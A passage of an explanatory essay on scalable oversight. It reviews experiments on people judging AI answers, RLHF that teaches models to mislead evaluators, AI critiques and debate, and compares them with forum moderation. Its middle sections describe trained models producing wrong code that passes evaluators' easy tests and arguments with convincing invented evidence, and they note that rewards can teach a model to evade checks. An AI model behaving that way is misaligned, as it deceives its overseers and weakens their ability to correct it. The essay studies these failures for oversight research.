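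Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, where a supervisor needs the most help. Most people who read a chatbot's answer on a forum see arguments for only one answer.

The second experiment gave people far more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Everyone saw an answer by GPT-4, and half also saw its suggestions for what to look up. The suggestions didn't help. Participants who had them scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert to useful information.

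On average, researching the AI's answer made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what you already believe. Someone who looks up three statements in an answer and finds them all true may trust its conclusion more, even though a fourth is wrong. The false buffer overflow report to curl also mixed true statements with a mistake.

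Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and this group also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two did very badly. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers lowered anyone's score, but I see no sign that the answers helped people who could search the web.

### Training a model on approval

Developers also use people's judgements to train models, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes answers with high predicted ratings more likely. If people rate a wrong answer highly, the training reinforces it.

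In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage but only three minutes to judge the answer. In a programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

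The 35 evaluators for the reading task were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. All of them earned more for correct judgements, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The researchers used 250 questions for each task.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' replies, and the other from people's ratings of arguments about similar passages. For programs, the reward depended on passing two easy tests.

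| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Judgements that were wrong | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Evaluators approved the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't making less effort.

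The programming task shows most clearly how this can happen. In a pilot study, people usually tried a program on two or three simple inputs. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its task. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with 0 as the largest so far and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger number. It works on 3, 8, 5 but returns 0 for −4, −2. If both easy tests use positive numbers, this program earns the same reward as a correct one.

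Programs that failed easy tests earned no reward, so training made them rarer. Evaluators had been good at catching these programs, and a larger share of the wrong programs that remained had faults that simple tests miss. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen them. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, so evaluators found the logic harder to follow and had to depend on their tests.

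The arguments in the reading task changed in a similar way. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards the model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. This is close to what Stack Overflow's moderators complained about in 2022. ChatGPT had also been through RLHF, so training on approval may partly explain why its wrong answers looked good, though these experiments can't show how much.

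### Faults in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later identified serious problems with the reading task. The code cut off each passage after 482 tokens (pieces of words), although the average passage had about 5,000. For 86–88% of the questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The model could therefore still learn to give convincing answers, but it could hardly learn to give correct ones.

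Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with full passages, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people don't have time to check a long text for every answer. They had not mentioned either point in their original paper.

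The critique doesn't change the fact that people accepted more of the trained model's wrong arguments, but it does make the reading experiment poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. The experiment is better evidence of what can happen when whoever gives the rewards can't check the answers, which is the problem scalable oversight is meant to address. The critique weakens the programming result less, because its reward came from running the code, but the cut-off descriptions may have inflated that result too.

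### Critiques written by models

Finding the fault in a fluent answer was the slow part of the volunteers' work, so a program that points out likely faults could save them a lot of time. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the faults in short summaries of longer texts. In some summaries, the writer had planted a subtle fault. People found the planted fault 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they saw eight critiques written by a model.

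People had no time limit, so the critiques did more than save time. The faults people listed with help were almost as likely to be valid as those they listed without it, with the writers of the summaries accepting 71% and 73% respectively. Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted faults.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code. The researchers compared it with paid reviewers who typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the bugs that other people had planted in the code than the reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred a model's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

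CriticGPT also invented bugs much more often than the reviewers did. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. When reviewers edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented bugs. The false reports sent to curl in 2025 show what can happen when senders leave this editing to the recipient.

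The same researchers ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another person read the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a confident critique may persuade a reviewer to see a problem that isn't there. Still, reviewers had clearly missed many faults on one careful reading.

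Written explanations didn't help Kaufman and Murali's programmers. Critiques could plausibly help more because they point to a particular line that might be wrong, which the reader can then check, whereas explanations give the reader reasons to accept the answer. Neither experiment tested this directly.

### Debate before a less informed judge

The hope behind debate is that a wrong argument will be easier to recognise when another model is trying to expose it.

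In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. Two copies of a model that could read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Software marked each quotation that exactly matched the story, so judges knew which quotations were real, though not whether they supported the argument. In a comparison condition, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

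The judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with the single adviser and 88% with a debate. When other AI models acted as judges, more persuasive debaters led to more correct decisions, but a more persuasive single adviser led to fewer. The machine-written comments on r/changemyview were more like the single adviser, since no equally capable model argued the other side.

Debate has also failed in several experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies in which short debates didn't make judges more accurate, or AI judges did about as well by answering directly. Its own experiments, with 507 people, are the largest recent test with human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated facts that few people know, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and had no hidden text to quote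 from.

Judges chose the true statement 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% afterwards (38 and 53 of 92 judges). They started below chance because about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic, which made the false statement seem more likely. A single adviser made no significant difference to accuracy (51% before, 49% after). Debate shifted people away from mistaken beliefs, but it's less certain that it made them better than chance, since 92 people tossing coins would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time.

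Combining several judges' answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues put judges into small groups and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65% after a debate. Letting the judges discuss the question afterwards did not raise accuracy further. Stack Overflow also combines votes, but the tick on an accepted answer can sway its voters, whereas the judges in this study answered before they knew what anyone else thought.

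A site with too few volunteers might want to use models as judges instead. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but it lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. For most of the other models, accuracy did not change significantly when they judged without instructions about what to believe.

Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues, who tested four kinds of oversight as games between AI models. Debate did best of the four when they were compared at the same gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised model, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model got stronger.

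### Paid judges and volunteers

Experimenters usually assign questions to people, pay them and set a time limit, whereas forum volunteers choose what to look at. A Stack Overflow regular can ignore a question about an unfamiliar library, so volunteers are probably more accurate on the posts they check than Wen and colleagues' evaluators would be. Bowman and colleagues also removed the two people who did best without help, because the design called for non-experts, but a forum depends on such people.

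The experiments provide little evidence about posts that nobody checks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had ten minutes to decide whether a court case met each of several requirements. If they ran out of time, the software marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. Stack Overflow effectively does the same, because an answer stays online until somebody objects to it. An estimate based only on how accurately people judge the answers they check would therefore understate how many wrong answers stay online.

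In most of these experiments, each person judged the output of a single model. After dozens of answers, people can learn a model's habits. For example, Bowman and colleagues' participants came to trust their chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic. Forum readers see text from many models, which posters may have edited or prompted in unusual ways, so they have fewer stable habits to learn. But they also have evidence that the experiments leave out, including the poster's history and other people's comments. A moderator can suspend one careless poster without affecting the rest, but a widely used model with a blind spot may repeat the same mistake for everyone who asks.

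Experimenters also know how often the model is wrong, and often choose the error rate themselves. Nobody on a forum knows the rate, and it changes whenever people switch models. The rate affects whether checking improves accuracy. Suppose a model gets 980 of 1,000 answers right, and a reviewer catches half of its 20 mistakes but also rejects 3% of its correct answers. The reviewer makes about 39 wrong decisions, while someone who accepts everything makes 20. Checking could still be worthwhile if one of the ten mistakes it caught was dangerous. A supervisor who suspects a model of deliberately misleading people has a further reason to check, because the model could be right nearly all the time and wrong on the few questions that matter most.

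### Deleting an answer or retraining the model

Deleting a wrong answer does not change the model that wrote it, so the next person who asks may get the same mistake. Volunteer moderators therefore had to deal with each new batch of posts as it came. A supervisor who can retrain the model has a large advantage over them, because a set of good corrections may prevent thousands of later mistakes.

But retraining also spreads the supervisor's errors. When a moderator overlooks a wrong answer, only that answer stays on the site, but a supervisor who rewards one makes the model slightly more likely to produce others that escape notice for the same reason.

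Retraining also makes it harder to keep a method of checking secret, as Stack Exchange's moderators tried to do with their list of signs. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, nobody told the model how evaluators tested programs, but rewarding it for programs that passed easy tests was enough to teach it to pass the evaluators' tests too. A developer who used the moderators' signs to decide which answers to reward would likewise train the model to leave out the signs, without necessarily making its answers more accurate. As a precaution, developers can keep some checks out of the training and use them only to measure the result, as sandwiching does with the experts' judgements.
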